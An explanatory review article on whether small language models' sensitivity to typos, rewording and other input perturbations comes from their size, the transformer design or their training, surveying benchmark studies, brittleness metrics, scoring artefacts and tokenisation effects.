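# Is brittleness in small language models built in, or can adversarial training and explanation regularisation remove it?

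## What does it mean to call a language model brittle, or its brittleness intrinsic?

A language model is brittle if its answers tend to become wrong when the input changes in ways that should not affect them. For example, a brittle model might identify ampicillin as an antibiotic but fail when the user types "ampicilin". People disagree about the cause. If brittleness comes from a model's size or the kind of network it is, then it is intrinsic, and anyone who uses a small model has to accept it. If it comes from how developers train the model, better training should remove it.

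A language model computes probabilities for pieces of text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The splitting follows fixed rules, so a typo that a human reader barely notices can turn a familiar token into several odd fragments. Nearly all current models then pass the embeddings through a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention step that mixes information between positions in the text and a feed-forward network that then transforms each position separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Older text classifiers such as Google's BERT (2018) use the same kind of layers but take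 in the whole text at once and output a label.

The parameters are the numbers inside the embeddings and layers. During training, a program feeds in text, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Pretraining does this on a huge body of general text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set chosen for some task, such as medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-2, the teaching example in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All four have the same vocabulary and design, and differ only in the number of layers and the length of the embeddings. In the smallest, twelve layers hold about 85 million parameters, and the table of token embeddings accounts for nearly all the rest. A researcher can therefore change either the architecture or the size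 of a model while keeping the other fixed.

Small language models have no widely accepted definition, according to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025). *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) proposes calling a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 covered most models below ten billion parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at seven billion, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) sets it at about four billion. Ten billion is a reasonable ceiling, and BERT and its relatives fall far below it.

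### Three failures that share a name

Researchers usually call the absence of brittleness "robustness", but they use the word loosely. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found it ill-defined across machine learning. *CLINIC* (2025), a collection of healthcare tests, distinguishes robustness from resistance to adversarial attacks, yet includes adversarial attacks in its robustness tests. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list seven dimensions of robustness, including fairness. Finding the causes of brittleness requires separating at least three kinds of failure: surface sensitivity, shortcut reliance and worst-case failure. A single multiple-choice question, "What is ampicillin?", can show how they differ.

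A model shows surface sensitivity when meaning-preserving perturbations, which are changes to the input that leave the correct answer the same, lead it to answer wrongly. For example, it picks the right description of ampicillin, then picks a wrong one when someone misspells the name, adds stray spaces or uses a brand name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped generic and brand names in two sets of medical exam questions and had physicians check the swaps. Accuracy dropped by 4% on average when brand names replaced generic ones. The larger models did worse on the exam even though they matched brand names to generic ones correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly.

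Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, made up drug names such as "dimicillin" by joining an invented stem to a real ending. They then asked ten models what each name meant, with "non-existent drug" among the options. The models were more likely to choose the definition implied by the ending, here an antibiotic, than they were for wholly invented words. They were relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In a way this is the reverse of surface sensitivity, since the correct answer has changed and the model's answer has not. But the same shortcut can cause brittleness in the strict sense when a rewording removes the cue without changing the correct answer, as when a real antibiotic is called by a brand name without "-cillin".

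Mo and colleagues also measured how far models depend on the ending when the drug is real. They replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense, and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct definition:

affix score = (*p* with only the ending real − *p* with neither part real) ÷ (*p* with the full name − *p* with neither part real)

The score is an average over ten nonsense variants. A value near 1 means that the model does about as well with the ending alone as with the whole name. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) gives the results for Olmo 3 7B, the institute's own open model. The ending appeared to drive the model's answers for 12–18% of 653 drugs, depending on the question format. For another 51–59%, the model's answer to the real name barely differed from its answer to a made-up one. The model relied more on the ending when a drug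 was rarer in the training text. These patterns are hard to detect from the model's answers and explanations. In a sample of 70 ending-driven drugs, Mo and colleagues found that Olmo chose the right definition 56 times and mentioned the ending in only 3 of those explanations.

Finding a worst-case failure takes a deliberate search by a person or a program. For example, a program can leave a question about ampicillin and its correct answer unchanged, but try one drug name after another among the wrong options until the model stops choosing the correct answer. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Biomedical Knowledge Robustness in Large Language Models by Query-Efficient Sampling Attacks*, ran this kind of search on models with billions of parameters, always swapping a name for another of the same type. *MedFuzz* (2024) uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker is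 given the correct answer and the target's earlier reasoning, and it repeatedly rewrites the question under instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged. An input deliberately altered in this way, within stated limits, is called an adversarial example. A model can cope with nearly every typo that real users make and still fail under such a search, because the search only has to find one input that causes an error.

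These failures can occur separately. Misspelling the first half of "ampicillin" leaves "-cillin" intact, so a model that relies entirely on the ending would pass the typo test for a bad reason. Likewise, if we made a model robust to typos, we would learn very little about how it handles dimicillin.

### Measuring brittleness

Suppose a researcher asks a model two test questions, each in four wordings, with wording A as the original. A 1 marks a correct answer and a 0 a wrong one.

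| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, is 100%. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on inputs altered in a stated way, and for wording B it is 50%. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording, which also gives 50%. The spread between the best and worst wordings is 50 percentage points. The measured worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true one because it covers only the wordings tested, and the model might also get question 1 wrong under a fifth wording.

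A further measure separates questions that are hard from questions whose wording matters. It comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, who count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question loses no information needed to reach it. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The law of total variance then gives

Var(*Y*) = Var[E(*Y* | item)] + E[Var(*Y* | item)]

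where E stands for an average. The first term is the item part: how much the questions' average scores differ from one another. The second is the wording part: how much the results for a single question vary across wordings, averaged over the questions.

In the table, the overall average is 6/8, or 0.75. The variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is its average times one minus its average, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions average 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the overall average, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. Question 1 has variance 0 and question 2 has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the wording part is their mean, 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875. The brittleness score is the wording part's share of the total, 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or two thirds.

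Why bother, when the spread is so much simpler? Change question 1's results to 0, 1, 0, 1. Every wording now scores exactly 50% and the spread is zero, yet both questions flip each time the wording changes, and the wording part makes up all of the variance. Something close to this happens in practice. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, and found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase although 8–23% of the answers changed. (Even the variance split would miss some of those changes, because it ignores a switch from one wrong answer to another.)

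The score is the share of total variance that comes from wording, so it can be high even when a model makes few errors. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each worded four ways, and gets one of the 400 answers wrong. Its total variance is only about 0.0025, but roughly three quarters of that is wording variance. By this measure the model looks more brittle than the one in the table, which got a quarter of its answers wrong. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside the accuracy figures.

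The same input can also produce different answers on different runs, because many models choose their tokens partly at random. The full formula has a third term for this run-to-run noise, but Romanou and colleagues ran each input only once and could not estimate it, so they treat their wording part as an upper bound. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which uses a related split, found that in comparisons between pairs of models, run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Wording can also have an effect of its own. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked genes of interest from identical data. For some models, a small change of wording produced a substantially different top-20 list, even though each wording gave nearly the same list on every run.

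The split also assumes that the wordings pose the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to have the same content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. If one wording asks for a letter and another for a paragraph, some of the apparent brittleness may be a difference between two tasks.

### Three readings of "intrinsic"

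Kumar and Mishra list "intrinsic model limitations" as one source of failure, alongside flaws in the data and outside attackers. That tells an engineer where to look, but it leaves open whether anyone could remove the limitation. "Intrinsic" can stand for at least three claims:

- The size claim: no network of this size could avoid the failure, whatever its design or training.
- The architecture claim: no model of this architecture, in practice no transformer, could avoid it, however trained.
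- The training claim: ordinary training produces the failure, but some other training would not.

The size claim and the architecture claim are both claims of impossibility, so a single counterexample refutes either. A network of any design with the same number of parameters refutes the size claim if it lacks the failure, and a transformer of any size refutes the architecture claim if it lacks the failure. A repair that changes neither architecture nor size therefore refutes both claims, but only for the failure it repairs.

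Such a repair must preserve the model's clean accuracy, since a model that answers "antibiotic" to every question is perfectly stable but useless. The test should include perturbations that were absent from training, because the model may otherwise have only memorised the ones it was trained on. The repair must also be in the network's parameters, because a spellchecker placed in front of the model may help users a great deal but leaves the network as brittle as before.

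The training claim is harder to refute. Its first half is false if models with ordinary training don't have the problem. Its second half is false only if no training could work, which someone might show by proving that no setting of the parameters avoids the failure. In an intermediate case, good settings exist but no practical training method finds them. Someone choosing a model for a clinic might as well call that brittleness intrinsic, even though the network could in principle do better.

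This is also why a failed repair is only weak evidence that brittleness is intrinsic. The researchers may have trained on the wrong perturbations, used too little data or stopped too early. Repeated failures by very different methods would be stronger evidence, but they still would not show that no method can work.

Even if small models are more brittle than large ones on average, size may not be the cause, because developers also train them differently. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* notes that small models typically learn from smaller data sets, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Either difference could explain the brittleness. Small models are not always more brittle, either. In the multiple-choice drug test, Mo and colleagues found that the ending influenced larger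 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, more than 7-billion-parameter ones.

Their study also includes a nearly controlled comparison, because Meditron3-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra medical training and the same architecture and size. Of all the models in the study, Meditron was the most prone to treat invented drugs as real, and in open-ended questions it often accepted even names with no genuine ending. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 7B was the most cautious in the additional tests, but it works through a problem in writing before it answers, so comparing it with ordinary Olmo is less controlled. Training evidently has a large effect on how often models fail this way, and medical training can make the failure more common. But none of these results amounts to a repair, because the failure became less frequent without disappearing.

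Two training methods try to remove brittleness without changing a model's architecture or size. Adversarial training trains the model on perturbations found by searching for ones that raise its error. Explanation regularisation penalises the model during training when its measured reasons for an answer differ from the desired ones, such as the words a person would mark as evidence. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) offered some early support for the first method. It found that high-performing biomedical models failed on adversarial examples, and that adversarial training made them more resistant.

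## How brittle are current models, and are small ones worse?

Every model in the tests below, including large commercial ones, makes more mistakes on garbled or reformatted questions. Small models usually do worse, but the gap is modest for most kinds of change, and some models with three or four billion parameters are steadier than others twice their size. Studies that look specifically for an effect of size have reached opposite conclusions, probably because they changed the questions in different ways, used different tasks, and started from very different levels of accuracy.

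### Fifteen ways to disturb a question

Romanou and colleagues, who devised the brittleness score explained earlier, ran the broadest of these tests. They used 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "of", merged words, split words, and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
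- Augmentation: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: different vocabulary, different sentence structure, or a free rewording, with GPT-4o as the writer.

By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos, which is far worse than most people's typing. GPT-5 compared 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest changes (typos, missing words, merges and splits) with their originals, and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. In one kind of failure, the change broke up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. So nearly all the questions were still answerable, though perhaps not as easily, and Romanou and colleagues did not measure how many more mistakes people would make on them.

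They tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The commercial models date from 2025, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The main results are averages across six sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (general and professional knowledge), ARC and GPQA (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The table gives each model's clean accuracy in per cent, then how many percentage points it lost under the most damaging change in each group.

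| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
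| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrasing lowered scores very little, except for GPT-5. The test may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning, since Romanou and colleagues ran it with almost none. In a smaller set of tests, three more small models (Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model) showed broadly the same pattern.

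Models were far more brittle when writing code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points.

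The brittleness score, the share of variance that comes from wording, was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Large open-weight models scored about as high as small ones. The score depends on the perturbations used, though, and a harsher set would raise it for every model. A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

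Users can easily make several of these changes at once. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on one model and one benchmark, Qwen3 8B on MMLU, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. One change rarely cancelled out another. The order also mattered, so splitting words and then adding typos can have a different effect from adding the typos first.

Reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5, the only model in this part of the study, slightly less brittle. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), so reasoning reduced the drop by about a seventh. The perturbations also lowered the quality of its reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, and lower-rated reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers.

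### Comparing sizes within a family

Models from different developers differ in much more than size, so it helps to compare models from the same family. Among the Qwen3 models, the word-level drop shrinks from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. In Llama 3.1, it shrinks from 9.4 points at 8 billion to 7.1 at 70 billion. Larger models have smaller drops in both families, but an eightfold increase in size reduced Qwen3's drop by only 1.8 points.

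The link between size and brittleness is less clear with padding. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen lost 16.5 points from quotation marks, more than twice as much as the 4-billion-parameter one. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 27.3 points, the largest drop for any model. Something other than size must explain this, perhaps a detail of training. In Llama 3.1, however, the small model lost about twice as many points as the large one.

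Counting points can hide part of the effect of size, because a model that starts near the level of random guessing has little to lose. One way to adjust for this is to ask how much of a model's advantage over guessing disappears:

share of advantage lost = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − guessing accuracy)

Guessing gives about 25% on these benchmarks, since most of the questions have four options. Llama 3.1 8B scores 18.5 points above that without typos and loses 9.3 of those points, or half, when typos are added. Llama 3.1 70B loses 7.1 of its 39.7 points, or 18%. The Qwen3 models lose 18%, 16% and 13%, from smallest to largest. By this measure, smaller models handle typos worse in both families, and much worse in Llama's case.

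### Larger models can lose more points

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, seem at first to contradict this. They tested 23 models, the smallest with 270 million parameters and the largest open-weight one with 235 billion. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the questions, either replacing words with synonyms or rearranging the sentences. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for rearrangement.

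On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more points to synonyms. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and points lost was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Larger models tended to lose fewer points on the other two tests. The correlation was −0.47 on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, where it answers open-ended clinical questions.

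Starting accuracy explains much of the MMLU result. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, which is what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points. It looks wonderfully robust because it had almost nothing to lose. Applying the formula above to the scores that Kostić and colleagues report gives a different picture:

| Model | Clean accuracy on MMLU | Points lost to synonyms | Share of advantage lost |
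|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

The Gemma models lose nearly the same share of their correct answers at every size, while in the Qwen family the smallest model loses the largest share. The Llama models are similar to Qwen, losing 21% at 3 and 8 billion parameters and 17% at 70 billion. The larger models therefore lose more points mainly because they started with more correct answers.

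Small models are more vulnerable on SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so even Llama 3.2 1B gets 57.8% of the original questions exactly right, and its score can fall a long way. On AMEGA, the 270-million-parameter Gemma's score fell 4.0 points from 15.7 out of 50, the largest drop of all 23 models.

The MMLU rewrites also probably do not all preserve meaning. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which could easily make a psychology student who knows the term hesitate. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but they describe no human check of whether it did. If a rewrite removes the term a question is testing, the resulting errors are not really brittleness, and they would mostly affect models that knew the term.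 This might be why synonyms lowered scores so much more here than in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, where new vocabulary in the questions lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by less than 0.6 points.

### Small models that differ from each other

Among small models, size is a poor guide to brittleness. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, all further trained to follow instructions. For each of five benchmarks, they asked 500 questions in several versions and measured the spread between a model's best and worst accuracy across four of those versions. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none of the five values was statistically distinguishable from zero.

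With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of model size. It does show that models of similar size can differ greatly. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, with 7.2 billion.

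A single model can be steady on one task and erratic on another. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy had a spread of only 3 points on SST-2, but 61 points on AG News, which involves classifying news items by topic. The SST-2 result is weak evidence against the size claim. It shows that a model with three billion parameters can keep almost the same accuracy across these four prompts, but its answers to individual questions may still have changed.

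Moving the instruction away from the text to be classified had an especially large effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee examined this change in five of the models, including Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B. Accuracy on SST-2 and AG News fell for all five, by between 6 and 47 points. On two reasoning benchmarks, the effect ranged from a 6-point loss to a 4-point gain. They suggest, but did not test, that a lone sentence separated from its instruction might look like text to continue rather than classify, while a long question makes its purpose clear by itself.

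### Where size helps most

Larger models have the clearest advantage when the task requires detecting an error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They sometimes planted an arithmetic error in those steps, such as 42 + 14 = 54. The error doesn't change the problem's correct answer, so a model that follows it to a wrong answer is brittle in the sense used here.

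Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22% when the steps contained such an error. Ministral 8B fell from 98% to 69%, and Mistral Large, from the same developer, fell from 97% to 89%. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%. Most of the small models started with nearly the same accuracy as the large ones, so starting accuracy cannot explain the difference here, although it did on MMLU.

Other disturbances to the reasoning showed much weaker effects of size. Aravindan and Kejriwal calculated a robustness ratio for each model, dividing its accuracy with the disturbance by its accuracy without it, and then fitted a line relating that ratio to size. Each tenfold increase in size raised the ratio by:

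- 0.194 for arithmetic errors
- 0.065 for changes of units
- 0.031 for missing steps
- 0.026 for a false claim that the problem's author believes a wrong result
- 0.006 for irrelevant extra remarks

The exact slopes are uncertain, because each one rests on 100 problems per model and on guesses about the size of the closed models. But their order makes sense. To recover from an arithmetic error, a model has to redo the calculation and reject the text it was given. Irrelevant remarks require no correction, and nearly all the models could already ignore them.

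Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found similar contrasts in seven newer small models with 0.42 to 27 billion parameters, five of them built on the Qwen3.5 family. All seven are decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Typos in 20% of the longer words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points, while adding an irrelevant sentence or removing capitals and punctuation changed it by at most 4 points.

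Size mattered much more on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "If the nurse left, the doctor stayed" contains the words "the nurse left" but does not imply that the nurse left. On examples of this type, the two models below one billion parameters were right only 16–21% of the time, far below chance. All the models with at least three billion parameters scored 89–94% on the whole test. Two of the seven models, Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, come from the same developer and the same Qwen family. They scored 68% and 93% on HANS.

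Reordering the answer options also changed more of the smaller Tev1's answers (9.8%) than the larger one's (2.9%). Yet larger models did worse when Delaunay put two questions about the same text into one request. This changed 15.2% of a 9-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of the 27-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no answers, but only 0.4% of Tev1-0.8B's answers of either kind.

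These results suggest that size helps most when a correct answer requires some further ability, such as checking a sum or parsing a sentence. It helps a little with typos. The choice of model often matters more than its size when a prompt contains padding, the instruction changes position or several questions are bundled together. None of these tests searches for the input most likely to make a model fail, so they don't show how size affects resistance to deliberate attack.

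### When the scoring is at fault

A model can also look brittle because a program has misread its answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee found this in their own work, with a prompt that asked the model to think step by step and give the letter of its answer on the last line. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the prompt appeared to cut the average accuracy of five models from 79.6% to 14.2%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program accepted an answer only if the response, or its last line, began with the correct letter. A response that ended with a sentence like "So the correct answer is B" was marked wrong. When they searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", average accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead gave each response back to the model and made it add a single letter, accuracy rose to 80.8%, so almost all of the 65-point drop had come from the scoring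 rule.

The first repair, the text search, also caused errors. Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the length limit, and the search then picked out the wrong letter. The model scored 71.0% with the search and 89.6% with the added letter.

A model that guesses should get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score well below that is a sign that something other than lost knowledge may be lowering it. All five models scored below chance before the repairs. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt had both quotation marks and worked examples. Their program reads only the letter between special answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earns nothing. The model probably broke this format often, although they do not report how often. Breaking the format is a real failure for anyone whose software relies on the tags,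 but it is weak evidence of whether the model could answer the question.

Claude Opus 4.5's results raise a similar doubt. The model scored 78.6% on clean questions in the main results but 92.0% in the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, which left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces also lowered its score less in that analysis, by an average of 2.8 points instead of about 5. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers might account for only part of the gap.

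The results of the other studies may also be partly artefacts. The largest spread that Karmakar and Chatterjee measured was 92 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SST-2. That model was trained to reason before answering, but they allowed it only 32 tokens, so it may sometimes have run out before it gave an answer. In the study by Aravindan and Kejriwal, many questions did not specify the units of the answer, so a model that gave the right duration in seconds could be marked wrong while one that gave it in minutes was marked right. When Delaunay first put two questions into one request, many of Tev1-0.8B's yes-or-no answers changed, but nearly all of those changes disappeared after an update to the software that ran the model.

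## Does the transformer's design cause the brittleness?

The design causes some of the brittleness. Splitting text into tokens makes typos more disruptive than they need to be, although models that read single letters or bytes also make mistakes on misspelt text. Attention could in principle amplify small changes to the input, but the main mathematical results about what transformers can learn suggest that they often react too little to small changes that matter.

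### How a typo changes the tokens

Most language models use a vocabulary of frequent strings, called tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build this vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay split into several.

A tokenizer with an invented vocabulary that contains "amp", "icillin", "ic" and "ilin" might split "ampicillin" into "amp" and "icillin", but the misspelling "ampicilin" into "amp", "ic" and "ilin". Dropping one letter out of ten replaces the token that marks the drug as a penicillin with two tokens that have unrelated embeddings, and moves every later token along by one place.

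Real tokenisers do the same. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), "doctor" is a single token for Llama 3.2, but the typo "doctro" becomes "do", "ct" and "ro". Some chemical names are split even when they are spelled correctly. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, splits "Dihydrogen" into "D", "ih", "yd" and "rogen". The pieces may also be tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" becomes "ass" and the rare token "sembly".

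Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much character and word edits change the token sequence in five families of tokeniser. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. Corrupting 10% of the characters disturbed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as deleting 10% of the words, partly because a text has more characters than words.

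Broken tokens don't fully explain the brittleness. For the same number of changed tokens, Tao and colleagues found that editing a word moved a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as editing a character. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models got the answer wrong, even though both words are single tokens.

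### Reading letters or bytes instead

A byte-level model uses one token per byte, which for plain English text means one per character, so a missing letter removes one token and leaves the others intact. If fragmentation causes the trouble with typos, such a model should handle them better.

Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a transformer that reads characters, and three transformers that read subwords (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). They fine-tuned all four the same way and scored them on how well their similarity ratings for pairs of sentences matched human ratings. With 10% of characters corrupted, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text and the others kept 49–55%. When words were deleted instead, all four kept 85–90%. These results support the fragmentation account, but differences in pretraining might explain some of the gap between CANINE and the others. Subword fragmentation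 also can't explain CANINE's own 30% loss, because CANINE doesn't use subwords.

Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters from the same starting point, with the same architecture and the same mixture of text, changing only the tokeniser. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, with and without realistic errors. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when the errors were added, as a percentage of its accuracy without them. ByT5 is the byte-level tokeniser, and TokenMonster is a subword tokeniser with an unusual design.

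| Change | ByT5 | TokenMonster | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (English) | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Typos such as "doctro" (English) | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Neighbouring key pressed (English) | 19 | 22 | 18 |
| Deleted characters (English) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| All categories and languages | 22 | 17 | 24 |

Reading bytes helped with some errors but not others. The English part of the test has only about 28 questions per type of change, so small differences, such as 17% against 15%, mean little. ByT5 was also at a disadvantage because all the models trained on the same number of tokens and its tokens are single bytes, so it saw 100 gigabytes of text while some others saw more than 450. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and found little change in robustness, but they did not retrain ByT5.

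TokenMonster did best overall, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps by limiting the number of ways the same word can be split. TokenMonster also had the lowest clean accuracy, 76% against an average of 84%.

The study concludes that the tokeniser matters more than size. This holds for the overall average, where models with the Llama tokeniser lost 26% at 300 million parameters and 22% at 7 billion. It doesn't hold for English noise, such as typos and scanning errors, where the loss fell from 20% to 9% as the model grew. That drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenisers.

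Byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and performance, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). Altıntaş and colleagues tried converting a finished subword model's predictions into byte-level ones without retraining. The average loss fell from 26% to 17%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 86% to 65%, so the conversion hardly counts as a repair.

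Other methods keep the subwords and reduce the harm. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes computing each token's embedding from the bytes that spell it, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar embeddings. In a small test with one training run and 110 pairs of prompts, typos still added just as many tokens but disturbed the model's predictions less on every overall measure. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports gains from BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges during training so that the model sees the same word split in several ways.

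Training on noisy text also helps. After Tao and colleagues trained a group of language models this way, corrupting 10% of the characters shifted the next-token probabilities by an average of 0.17 instead of 0.30, where the maximum is 0.69. The tokenisers had not changed, so a good part of the harm from typos must come from training.

### How sensitive attention is

In an attention step, the model computes a score for every position that it can look at. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

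*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/*τ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*τ*)

Here *u*ᵢ is the score of position *i*, *p*ᵢ is its weight, and *τ* is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. The output is an average of vectors from those positions, weighted by *p*. Because exponentials grow quickly, one might worry that a slight change in the scores could shift the model's attention from one word to another.

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, worked out exactly how far the weights can move. Suppose that each score may change by up to a tiny amount *ε*. If we add up the changes in all the weights, ignoring their signs, the largest possible total is

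*ε* × *θ*/*τ*, where *θ* = 4 × the largest value of *p*(*S*) × (1 − *p*(*S*))

*S* can be any group of positions, and *p*(*S*) is the group's total weight. So *θ* measures how evenly the weights can be divided into two groups. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 divide evenly into 0.5 and 0.5, which gives *θ* its maximum of 1. If one position has a weight of 0.9, the most even division is 0.9 and 0.1, and *θ* is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Attention is therefore hardest to shift when it is concentrated on one position.

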